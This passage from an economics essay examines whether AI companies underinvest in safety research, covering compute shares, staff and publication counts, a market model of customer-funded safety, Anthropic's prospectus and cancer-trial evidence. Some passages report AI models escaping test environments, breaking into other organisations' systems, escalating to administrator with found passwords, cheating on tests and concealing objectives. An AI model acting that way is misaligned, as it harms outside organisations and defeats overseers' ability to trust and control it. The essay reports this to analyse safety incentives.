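The people who described the refusals to Fortune were anonymous, and most research teams at an AI company want more chips than they get. Until it closed the team, OpenAI could also have said that it had more than three years left to keep its promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. After that, outsiders had no separate team whose budget they could compare with the promise.

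More safety researchers left that summer, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, according to Fortune (2024). Burns had led the team's research on weak teachers and strong students, the problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in April 2026. OpenAI had paid for ideas that a competitor later built on, the kind of spillover that Nelson and Arrow thought would discourage research.

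### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic released its figures on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

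From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, safety's share was about 12 percent, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Both figures exclude the chips that serve customers, so they are hard to compare with OpenAI's promise, which covered all compute. If, hypothetically, half of Anthropic's compute served customers, the 6 percent would be 3 percent of the total.

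Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities research if the work advanced safety and capabilities equally. By that rule, a method that stops a model from inventing facts could count as capabilities research, since it also makes a better product. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic also left out the compute for its safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content.

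Classifiers are safeguards: they use compute to watch or filter the models running today, while safety research produces knowledge that can make later models safer. OpenAI's new monitoring system is also a safeguard. It adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised for research.

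If the AI-led research was part of the same total, it can't have used much more than half of the research compute. Otherwise, its 12 percent safety share would have raised safety's overall share above 6 percent, even with no safety research anywhere else. If it used a quarter, safety must have received 4 percent of the rest. Large training runs probably explain the gap between 6 and 12 percent, because they use many chips and Anthropic would count most of these runs as capabilities research.

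Deciding what counts as AI-led also takes judgement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 types. Claude studied how staff and agents did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it AI did. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. The 26 percent is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the compute.

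One week is a short sample because safety's share of research compute can change whenever a large training run starts or stops. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety and 50 for one large training run. When the run ends and the company moves those 50 units to serving customers, safety's share rises from 6 to 12 percent, although nobody has done any more safety research. A single week therefore gives a rough idea of the share's size but doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Anthropic intends to keep publishing its measurements, and a series would be more useful, especially if it showed the amount of safety compute as well as the share.

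Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check such figures, with access close to that of its own risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much the public might learn from this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Outside evaluators might similarly confirm a safety share without revealing what Anthropic had counted as safety.

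### Counting people and papers

Staff numbers are another measure of a company's priorities. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She described investment in safety roles as looking like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems.

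Counts like this depend on job titles. An engineer who stops a coding agent from cheating on tests may belong to a product team, while someone with "safety" in their title may work on reviewing customers' misuse. Headcount is also a worse measure of research effort as agents take over the labour. KSL reports that in August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, none of which a staff count would include.

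Publications are easier for outsiders to count. Lennart Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety, then estimated how safety's share changed over time. It rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised him because people who work on AI safety tend to think of it as the most committed of the three. The samples were small, and the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

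Readers of Finke's study quickly noticed that his count for Anthropic was too low, because he had not searched the separate website where the company puts many of its alignment posts. DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work. All three companies keep most of their capabilities research on language models private, which makes safety look like a larger part. If a company with 5 safety projects and 95 capabilities projects published four of each, half of its papers would be about safety, though only a twentieth of its projects were. Finke also gave a brief blog post the same weight as a paper that took a year. His method measures what companies publish more than what they work on, so it is better evidence of knowledge spillovers than of effort.

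Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published a figure like Anthropic's 6 percent. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how much compute each of these three companies uses, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but its totals combine research, training and serving customers, so even accurate totals would not show how much goes to safety. This lack of comparable figures is one argument for compulsory disclosure.

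### Why a small share can be enough

A 6 percent share may be low partly because projects differ enormously in how much compute they need. In Anthropic's August experiment, a typical trial took about 30 minutes on one chip, whereas training a leading model takes a large data centre. If a laboratory has five safety teams that each need 1 unit of compute and five capabilities teams that each need 20, safety gets less than 5 percent of the compute even when every team gets all it needs. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic said of its own figure that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training.

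The amount of compute given to safety also matters more than the share when the total is growing fast. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the spending at that recent rate went to research, and 6 percent of that half went to safety, safety would get about $1.2 billion a year, almost three times what Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023. The half is only a guess, but safety would still get more than the 2023 total as long as research gets more than about a fifth of the spending.

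The share can also vary widely with the definition of safety research, even when the researchers' work is the same. Proposals to slow AI development by capping the compute that companies use for capabilities need a rule for what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest one that deliberately errs towards calling work capabilities research, because companies under a cap would relabel whatever they could. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research, which would make every company's safety share zero. A company that wanted credit for a high share would instead count every improvement in reliability as safety.

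Underinvestment, in the economic sense, depends on the value of the safety research a company left undone. OpenAI's refusals of safety researchers' requests are better evidence of it than any percentage of compute, because they suggest that the researchers had projects ready and lacked only chips to run them. The evidence is incomplete because a company short of chips also refuses requests from capabilities teams. Showing underinvestment would also require an estimate of what the rejected safety projects would have been worth, and economists have only begun to calculate how much safety research would be enough.

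### Will companies put their AI researchers on alignment?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to have AI systems help people supervise and align more capable ones. This approach is sometimes called alignment bootstrapping, because each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. It works only if companies assign enough automated researchers to the job. One argument for doubting that they will is based on how they use their human researchers.

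AI companies assign only a small minority of their human researchers to alignment. When AI systems can do the same work, companies will presumably assign them in the same way. If it made sense to put most of these AI systems on alignment, it would arguably make sense to put most human researchers on it too, and companies don't. The first company to build such a system would also probably have a rival only months behind, so it could keep saying that it had to advance capabilities to stay ahead.

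Anthropic's July figures partly support the prediction. Safety received 12 percent of the AI-led research, which is a small minority but a larger share than it received of research compute overall. Companies can therefore divide their agents' work differently from their chips.

The small model from earlier gives the prediction some theoretical support. In that model, a laboratory spends aB on each kind of research whatever the price, so cheaper AI labour doesn't change safety's share of spending unless something else changes a or B.

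Even so, a constant share might be enough, because 5 percent of a huge AI workforce could do far more than 5 percent of today's staff. Whether it would be enough in time depends on how fast capabilities advance. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on alignment, and is ten years away from building a dangerous system. Its alignment staff will do 500 researcher-years of work before then. If AI agents multiply all of the company's research labour by ten, alignment will have the equivalent of 500 researchers. But if capabilities also advance ten times as fast, the dangerous system will arrive after one year, and the alignment work done by then will still be 500 researcher-years.

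So a constant share of a larger workforce gets the same amount of alignment work done before it is needed, or more if capabilities speed up by less than the workforce grows. But people who check the agents' work would be worse off, because they would have one year to do it instead of ten.

Capabilities might well speed up by less than the workforce grows, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

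progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is only 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. If alignment research depends less on compute, this bottleneck slows it less. In the table, alignment has invented exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, and its share of both is assumed to stay constant. Labour grows tenfold in every row. The last column is the speed-up in alignment divided by the speed-up in capabilities. This ratio compares the alignment progress made by the time capabilities reach a given level with the progress made by that level in a world without the agents.

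| Growth in research compute | Capabilities speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Alignment progress by a given capabilities level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 times | 6.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Fourfold | 6.6 times | 8.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Tenfold | 10 times | 10 times | Unchanged |

If compute stays fixed, alignment gains considerably on capabilities. That advantage shrinks as the company buys more chips and disappears once compute has grown as much as labour. Tadepalli argues that companies have a strong incentive to buy those chips, because more productive researchers make compute more valuable. The evidence from Anthropic fits his argument. Its spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, by You's estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities there advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace and saw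 no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half once he counts the extra compute.

Nobody has good estimates of the exponents for alignment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing data may not capture whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposes measures that companies could track to find out. The answer probably differs between kinds of alignment work, since conceptual work and short trials on small models need far less compute than studies of agents that work for days.

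Companies might also raise safety's share as the danger gets closer. A company that thinks its current models are fairly safe could reasonably put few people on alignment today, and might assign more if a model frightened it. In the small model, this would be a rise in B for safety. In the earlier example, with 10 units for safety and 50 for capabilities research, tripling the value of safety research alone would raise its share of spending from 17 to 38 percent. If the value of winning the race also triples, the share stays at 17 percent. Systems powerful enough to be dangerous would probably also be very profitable, so both values could rise together.

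In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed a statement warning that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In August, after strong results from an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. As Constantin describes, OpenAI disclosed that month that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

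These decisions required sacrifices, which counts against the view that competition always overrides safety. A pause in capabilities research can help even if no chips move to safety, because it gives alignment researchers more time before the next model arrives. Gan similarly points out that taking compute for safety from capabilities research delays dangerous models, while taking it from customers doesn't change when those models arrive.

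But OpenAI used the two weeks to harden and test its research systems, which is closer to running safeguards than to alignment research. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. In their statement, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace, and Amodei later called for coordination too. This suggests that many people inside these companies do not expect any one of them to slow down for long by itself. OpenAI also acted after a break-in that had already harmed another company. A model that behaved well in tests while concealing dangerous aims would give no such warning, so companies would have to fund research on that danger before any incident occurred.

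## Safety that business customers will pay for

Most misbehaviour by AI systems gives some warning, often a customer's complaint. Suppose someone asks a travel agency's chatbot about the terms for cancelling a booking. The chatbot gives incorrect legal advice that it wasn't qualified to give, and the agency loses money and some of its reputation. The agency would pay more for a chatbot that did this less often. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, starts from this example and works out how much safety businesses like this agency would buy.

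This is the strongest version of the argument that markets fund safety, because nobody in the model cares about safety for its own sake. Even the company that makes the chatbot loses nothing directly when the chatbot misbehaves, and it invests in safety only because it can charge more for a safer product.

### The travel agency and its supplier

One company, the provider, sells access to an AI model to two or more firms that compete with each other. The AI lowers each firm's costs but sometimes causes accidents, which the firm pays for. Everyone maximises profit, and they act in this order:

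1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do for its own product, for example with its private data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and demand sets the prices.

When a firm and the provider bargain, they split what they gain from doing business together, and the provider's share depends on its bargaining power. The provider has already paid for training by then, so it can't threaten to withhold the training if the fee is too low.

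A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b/n^β,

where n is the total amount of safety training. The a here is a cost in dollars and has nothing to do with appropriability, which had the same letter in the earlier model. It covers production and the accidents that no amount of training prevents. The second term is the cost of preventable accidents, which starts at b when n is 1 and falls as training increases. A higher β means it falls faster. Tsoy takes this shape from neural scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI models' errors shrink as their training data grows. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb had used the same curve in 2002 to study how much companies should spend on computer security.

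In an invented example, an agency has 100,000 bookings a year, b is $1, β is 0.5 and a unit of safety training costs $50. Accident costs then halve each time the amount of training quadruples.

| Units of safety training | Preventable accident cost per booking | Accident cost for all bookings | Cost of training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $100,000 | $50 | $100,050 |
| 25 | $0.20 | $20,000 | $1,250 | $21,250 |
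| 100 | $0.10 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 400 | $0.05 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

The agency does best with 100 units. It could halve its accidents again, but that would cost three times what it saved. In general, the best amount is

n = (βbs/p)^(1/(1+β)),

where p is the price of a unit of training and s is how much the agency's profit rises when its cost per booking falls by a dollar. If the number of bookings is fixed, s is 100,000, and n is 1,000 to the power of two thirds, or 100.

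### Competition raises spending on safety

The number of bookings isn't fixed, though. An agency with lower costs than its rivals can attract some of their customers, so s is more than 100,000. Suppose there are five agencies whose services score 0.8 for similarity, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Tsoy's equations imply that an agency gains $1.41 per booking if it cuts its cost by a dollar while its rivals' costs stay the same. s is then 141,000, and each agency buys 126 units of safety training.

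If all five agencies cut their costs together, none gains an advantage. Each agency keeps only 38 cents per booking, and travellers get about 81 cents through lower prices. The two add up to more than a dollar because lower prices also bring in new bookings. The agencies' combined profit would be highest if each bought 53 units, but competition makes them buy more than twice that.

Business stealing therefore raises safety spending here, whereas in the earlier model it drew compute away from safety. The effect differs because accidents now cost the agencies money, and the agencies compete on cost.

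Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. They can even invest more than is best for the companies and their customers combined (112 units in this example). This requires at least three close competitors, and with exactly three, their services have to score above about 0.78. But with more competitors, each firm sells less and so has less reason to pay for training.

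The figure of 112 includes travellers' gains from lower prices but not the harm that bad advice does to them. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix. If training can prevent all of it, and the traveller loses as much as the agency in each accident, the best amount in the example rises to 169 units, so the agencies' 126 is too little. The agencies underinvest once travellers' uncompensated losses exceed about 22 percent of the agencies' own. Harm to people outside this market would raise the best amount further.

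### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's training improves every agency's chatbot at once, so it can replace five separate efforts, but it usually fits each agency's needs less well than training on the agency's own data. Agencies do less of their own training as the provider does more.

Suppose the provider pays only $12.50 for a unit of training, and n units of its training are as useful to an agency as √n units of the agency's own. The provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, and the provider charges a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model. If the provider raises its training from 25 units to 100, each agency can drop 5 units of its own. The extra training costs the provider $937.50 and saves the five agencies a total of $1,250, so the provider and agencies together would gain $312.50. But the provider gets only half of the saving through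 higher fees, so it would lose $312.50 by expanding, and it stops at 25 units.

The agencies would pay for the other 75 units if they could agree on it in advance, but they negotiate separately, and only after the provider has trained the model. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. Charging by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, makes the problem worse than charging a subscription does, because higher fees then raise the agencies' cost per booking and reduce their sales. In the example, the provider would stop at about 13 units.

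Accidents don't increase in this case, because the agencies do the safety work that the provider left undone. But they waste money by each repeating work that the provider could have done once. The provider's choice matters more where customers can't do the work themselves. A travel agency can train a chatbot on its cancellation policy, but it can hardly find out whether the underlying model has hidden aims.

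When the provider does all the training, the outcome is less certain. Competition raises the amount the agencies will pay for safety, perhaps above what is best for the industry, but bargaining keeps the provider from receiving the full amount. Either effect can be larger, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest.

Having several providers lowers the fees, since a firm can threaten to leave, but it doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety, as long as switching is costly enough to leave the providers some profit. If the firms use a free open-weight model that anyone can download, no provider earns fees from safety training. Each firm then has only the training it does itself, and total safety is generally lower.

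### Audits, fines, minimum standards and subsidies

Tsoy also uses the model to compare policies. A minimum standard for the agencies' finished chatbots has no effect if they already exceed it, as they would a standard of 100 units in the example. A standard of 200 would force every agency to do more, unless the provider supplied the difference. In this model, a minimum standard never leads the provider to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari had found that weak safety rules could backfire, but their earlier model had only one firm buying from the provider and treated bargaining more simply. If standards are very strict, the agencies may give up on AI.

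Auditing the provider's model addresses the bargaining problem more directly. If the auditor required 100 units, the provider and the agencies together would gain the $312.50 they had failed to gain on their own, though the provider would be worse off. A moderate requirement always helps overall, as long as the firms still do some training of their own. If the requirement is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

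Fines work by making accidents more expensive. Doubling b to $2 would raise the agencies' 126 units to about 200. Fines cost the government nothing, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI.

Safety depends little on whether the law charges the provider or the agencies for an accident. If the government moves part of an existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety stays the same. New liability increases investment in safety where training can prevent the accidents. Where it can't, new liability mostly makes the business smaller, which can reduce spending on safety.

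Subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money. They should go to whoever does the last unit of training, which is the firms if they still train their own products and the provider if the firms have stopped. A government could fund part of a provider's subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit from it.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with accurate audits and fines large enough to deter evasion. This is a strong assumption for AI. Anthropic's research agents cheated on tests that careful people had designed, and a company under audit has similar reasons to look for gaps. The model also assumes that AI lowers firms' costs only modestly, so no firm can use it to drive competitors out of business.

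The model's most important limit, which Tsoy acknowledges, is that it covers small errors and not catastrophes. The cost curve applies only if accidents are frequent enough to count and cheap enough for the company to pay for. A company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident would do $10 trillion of damage and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, its owners have no financial reason to care about the other $9 trillion.

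### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic described its own incentives in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The filing contains its prospectus, which tells investors about the business and its risks.

Anthropic's commercial incentives for safety seem stronger than those of Tsoy's provider. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's warning that any safety-related incident or controversy "could prove significantly damaging to our business", regardless of fault. So Anthropic expects its models' misbehavior to harm it directly, as well as through lower fees. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), it also told investors that the damage from a catastrophic accident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. This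 is relevant to later proposals for compulsory insurance, and it means that much of the damage would fall on other people.

Competition gives Anthropic priorities other than safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company ties its success largely to having the best frontier models and acknowledges that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean that managers expect the event. But this warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that customer demand alone will make safety measures keep pace with capabilities.

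In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, reads the document sceptically. He describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without this. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible, and so played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He notes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic told investors that it favours industry-wide rules on using AI to speed up AI development, and that such rules could slow its own growth.

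Anthropic is a customer for its own safety work because it is automating its research. In passages that Nolan quotes, it says that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce faults into future models. Like the travel agency, a laboratory that relies on its agents loses money when they misbehave, so it has good reason to align the ones it uses every day.

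This incentive depends on someone noticing the misbehaviour. Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. The agency eventually hears about it if a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but a developer whose agent quietly does poor safety research may not see any financial cost for years.

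Customers notice ordinary quality and react fast. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for a company that had been growing much faster. He partly blames a period when rivals' models compared well with Anthropic's in practical use. Mills points out that Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and that some of its agreements require minimum payments even if demand drops. A company in this position has strong reasons to work on whatever customers will notice in the next few months, which includes reliability but excludes much of alignment research.

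Some customers also want fewer restrictions. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still fighting over that label in court. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The dispute was about permitted uses rather than alignment research, but it shows that caution can also lose sales.

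Anthropic can spend more on safety than its customers would pay for, if the people who control it want to. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests with responsible AI development and the interests of the people it affects. A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force cuts in safety research. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which Mowshowitz regards as a sensible governance body but not a safety body.

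At Anthropic's stock market debut in November, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Critics told investors and the public to expect that commitment to be tested. Much will depend on seven people, whose share of the vote doesn't protect them from losing customers.

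### When safety work improves the product

Optimists think the conflict between safety and profit will mostly go away. Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and Trent Hodgeson of the software company AE Studio argued in 2025 that alignment could be the "clean energy" of AI. Solar power cost more than coal until years of investment made it cheap. Alignment might likewise look like a burden now but turn out to make AI systems work better.

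The alignment tax is AI researchers' term for the usefulness a model loses when it is made safer. Optimists claim that some safety methods have a negative tax, meaning they make the model more useful, so a company would adopt them even if it cared only about sales. The best example is still reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In Tsoy's model, more safety training never makes the AI less useful, because the firm trains for the mix of safety and usefulness that costs it least, and more data only helps it find that mix. This assumption is reasonable for a travel chatbot, but it would be less so for a method that, for example, made an agent stop and ask a person before every risky step.

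Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika raised the opposite worry in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). If a safety method also makes models more capable, it may bring dangerous systems closer while seeming to make them safer. They wanted researchers to look for methods that improve safety relative to capabilities, and to check that their work didn't mainly improve capabilities. As one example, they split truthfulness into accuracy (true beliefs about the world), calibration (the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model believes). They counted calibration and honesty as safety goals, but accuracy as a capability. Learning more about the world can make a model more truthful and more capable without making it more honest.

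Greater use can also cancel out an improvement in safety. If a new method halves accidents per task, and customers respond by giving the model three times as many tasks, total accidents rise by half. When adding harm to consumers, Tsoy finds a version of this effect in which safer AI lowers costs, firms sell more, and the accidents that training can't prevent become more common. The comparison with clean energy is weak here because a solar panel can replace a coal plant, while a more reliable agent often leads people to use agents for jobs they would not have trusted them with before.

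Still, avoiding all overlap with capabilities work would be a bad rule. An unreliable model is also dangerous, and companies will keep improving capabilities whether or not alignment researchers help them. A method that speeds up capabilities by a week and prevents a serious kind of failure is probably worth having. But companies will readily pay for methods with a large commercial benefit, while the methods Hendrycks and Mazeika most want, which add safety and little else, are the hardest to sell.

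### What customers will and won't buy

A customer will pay for alignment research when it suffers from the failure itself and can tell that one model fails less than another.

| Kind of work | Who suffers without it | Can the buyer tell? | Will customers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and accuracy | Mostly the customer | Usually, in ordinary use | Yes |
| Following instructions | Mostly the customer | Yes | Yes |
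| Resisting instructions hidden in documents | The customer and its own clients | From tests, or after an attack | Yes |
| Filters against misuse | Strangers, and sometimes the customer's reputation | In part | For their own public products |
| Evidence that a model is unsafe | Often strangers | Rarely | Little |
| Methods for supervising future systems | Future users and strangers | No | Little |

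The work in the first three rows is similar to Tsoy's travel agency case, and agents have already made some of it cheaper. Competition might even supply too much of this work by some measures.

Only some customers will pay for misuse filters. A bank will, because it doesn't want its chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. But a criminal who uses a model to break into computers is also a customer, and would prefer a model without the filter. The provider has to pay for protection against that customer itself, out of concern for its reputation, fear of regulation or conscience.

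Buyers might pay for evidence that a model is safe, and a bank's compliance department may insist on it. But research that could show a model to be unsafe is a much worse investment for its developer. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, which the company would have to fix before launch, costing it $500 million in delay. Fixing the flaw would save the company $200 million in later losses and save outsiders $2 billion. On average, running the test gains $84 million for the company and outsiders combined but loses the company $16 million. The company does better to skip the test unless it cares about the outsiders or expects someone else to find the flaw.

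Publishing what it finds can hurt Anthropic further. In the prospectus passages that Lansing quotes, the company complains that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny, and that they could hold it to stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors". It still disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The affected organisations were not testing or buying the models, so they had no way to pay for safer ones.

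Methods for supervising future systems have the fewest buyers. The travel agency wants a better chatbot this year and gains nothing from a way to check the work of an AI that doesn't exist yet. By the time such a system is on sale, the agency may have changed suppliers, and competitors may have copied the method. A laboratory that plans to build such a system has a reason to pay, since it will need to trust what it builds. But it must spend the money now, while racing to release its next model, for a return that may be years away.

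## Cancer drug trials: what happens to research that pays off late

Economists can rarely show that companies avoided a valuable project because it would take too long to pay off. Companies don't publish the ideas they dropped. As Williams argued in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2015), it is also hard to tell whether research is missing because of bad incentives or because nobody wanted the product or the science wasn't ready. The best measurements come from cancer drugs, where trial length depends heavily on how long the patients live.

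A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most of the patients would otherwise die within a year or two. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a 3-year trial of a drug for men whose cancer had spread. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that was still confined to the prostate area.

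### Why delay costs a company more than it costs society

A US patent lasts 20 years from the day the company files. Drug companies file before they start trials, because a competitor might otherwise file first. An 18-year trial therefore leaves about two years of sales before other manufacturers can copy the drug. Patients may keep benefiting for decades, but the company earns little from that. Investors may also be more impatient than society should be, so they give distant profits even less weight.

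Society prefers quick results too, so a shortage of long trials doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The problem arises because the company's reward shrinks faster than the value to society. Let δ be the weight that society gives to a benefit next year compared with the same benefit this year, allowing for interest and for the chance that a better drug comes along. If the trial takes t years and the company is as patient as society, its years of protected sales make up this share of the drug's useful life:

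1 − δ^(20−t).

The table uses an invented δ of 0.95, so in the last column the company takes a further 5 percent off for each year it waits.

| Length of trial | Company's share if it is as patient as society | Company's share if it is more impatient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 58% | 36% |
| 10 years | 40% | 20% |
| 18 years | 10% | 4% |
| 20 years or more | 0% | 0% |

Even during the protected years, the company can't charge patients for everything the drug is worth to them. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies keep 2 to 20 percent of the social value of their innovations. A long delay lowers that share further, which means a lower *a* in the small model from earlier.

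### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Budish and colleagues collected cancer trials from a government registry covering 1973 to 2011 and matched them with survival records. They sorted patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Cancers that had spread to distant organs, with a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that hadn't spread, with a survival rate of about 70 percent, had about 6,000. Only about 500 trials tried to prevent cancer.

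Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials, on average. The gap was somewhat larger once the economists adjusted for the number of patients, so small markets don't explain it. But treatments for early cancers might be harder to improve, or patients with early cancers might care less about new drugs.

Blood cancers offer a way to test those explanations. Doctors can see whether a leukaemia drug is working by counting blood cells and examining bone marrow, and regulators accept the results as evidence. These measures are called surrogate endpoints because they stand in for the outcome patients care about. In the study, regulators used surrogate endpoints to approve 92 percent of blood cancer drugs and 53 percent of drugs for other cancers. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers.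 This figure includes both public and private trials, although the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports it as private investment in *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Trials became rarer as survival rose for other cancers, but not for blood cancers.

Among the deadliest cancers, where patients die so quickly that a surrogate endpoint saves little time, Budish and colleagues found that blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers. If blood cancers drew more trials just because they were easier to study, they should have had more here too. This is good evidence against any advantage that all blood cancers share, though it can't rule out one that is larger for the more survivable blood cancers.

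The blood cancer comparison shows that shorter trials attract research, but a government not seeking profit would also run more trials if they were shorter. So the economists compared publicly and privately funded trials. When survival rose by 10 percentage points, publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent and privately funded ones by about 13 percent. Apart from a few entries that were probably typing errors, the public sector paid for every trial longer than 20 years whose funder was known. The registry named no funder for about half of all trials, which makes the comparison less certain. Public agencies may also have filled gaps left by companies, in which case the two percentages don't directly measure how far companies depart from what society wants.

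Cancer prevention fits the same pattern. US regulators had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and each approval relied on a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting decades to see whether cancers developed.

Budish and colleagues estimated the harm from the delays by assuming that survival for other cancers had improved between 1973 and 2003 as it did for blood cancers. Patients would then have gained an average of about one year of life, or 890,000 life-years in total for Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone. At $100,000 per life-year, that is worth $89 billion, with an uncertainty range of $7 billion to $172 billion. Bad incentives don't account for all of this loss, because shorter trials would have helped patients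 even if companies had been choosing the research that society wanted.

### How much patents explain

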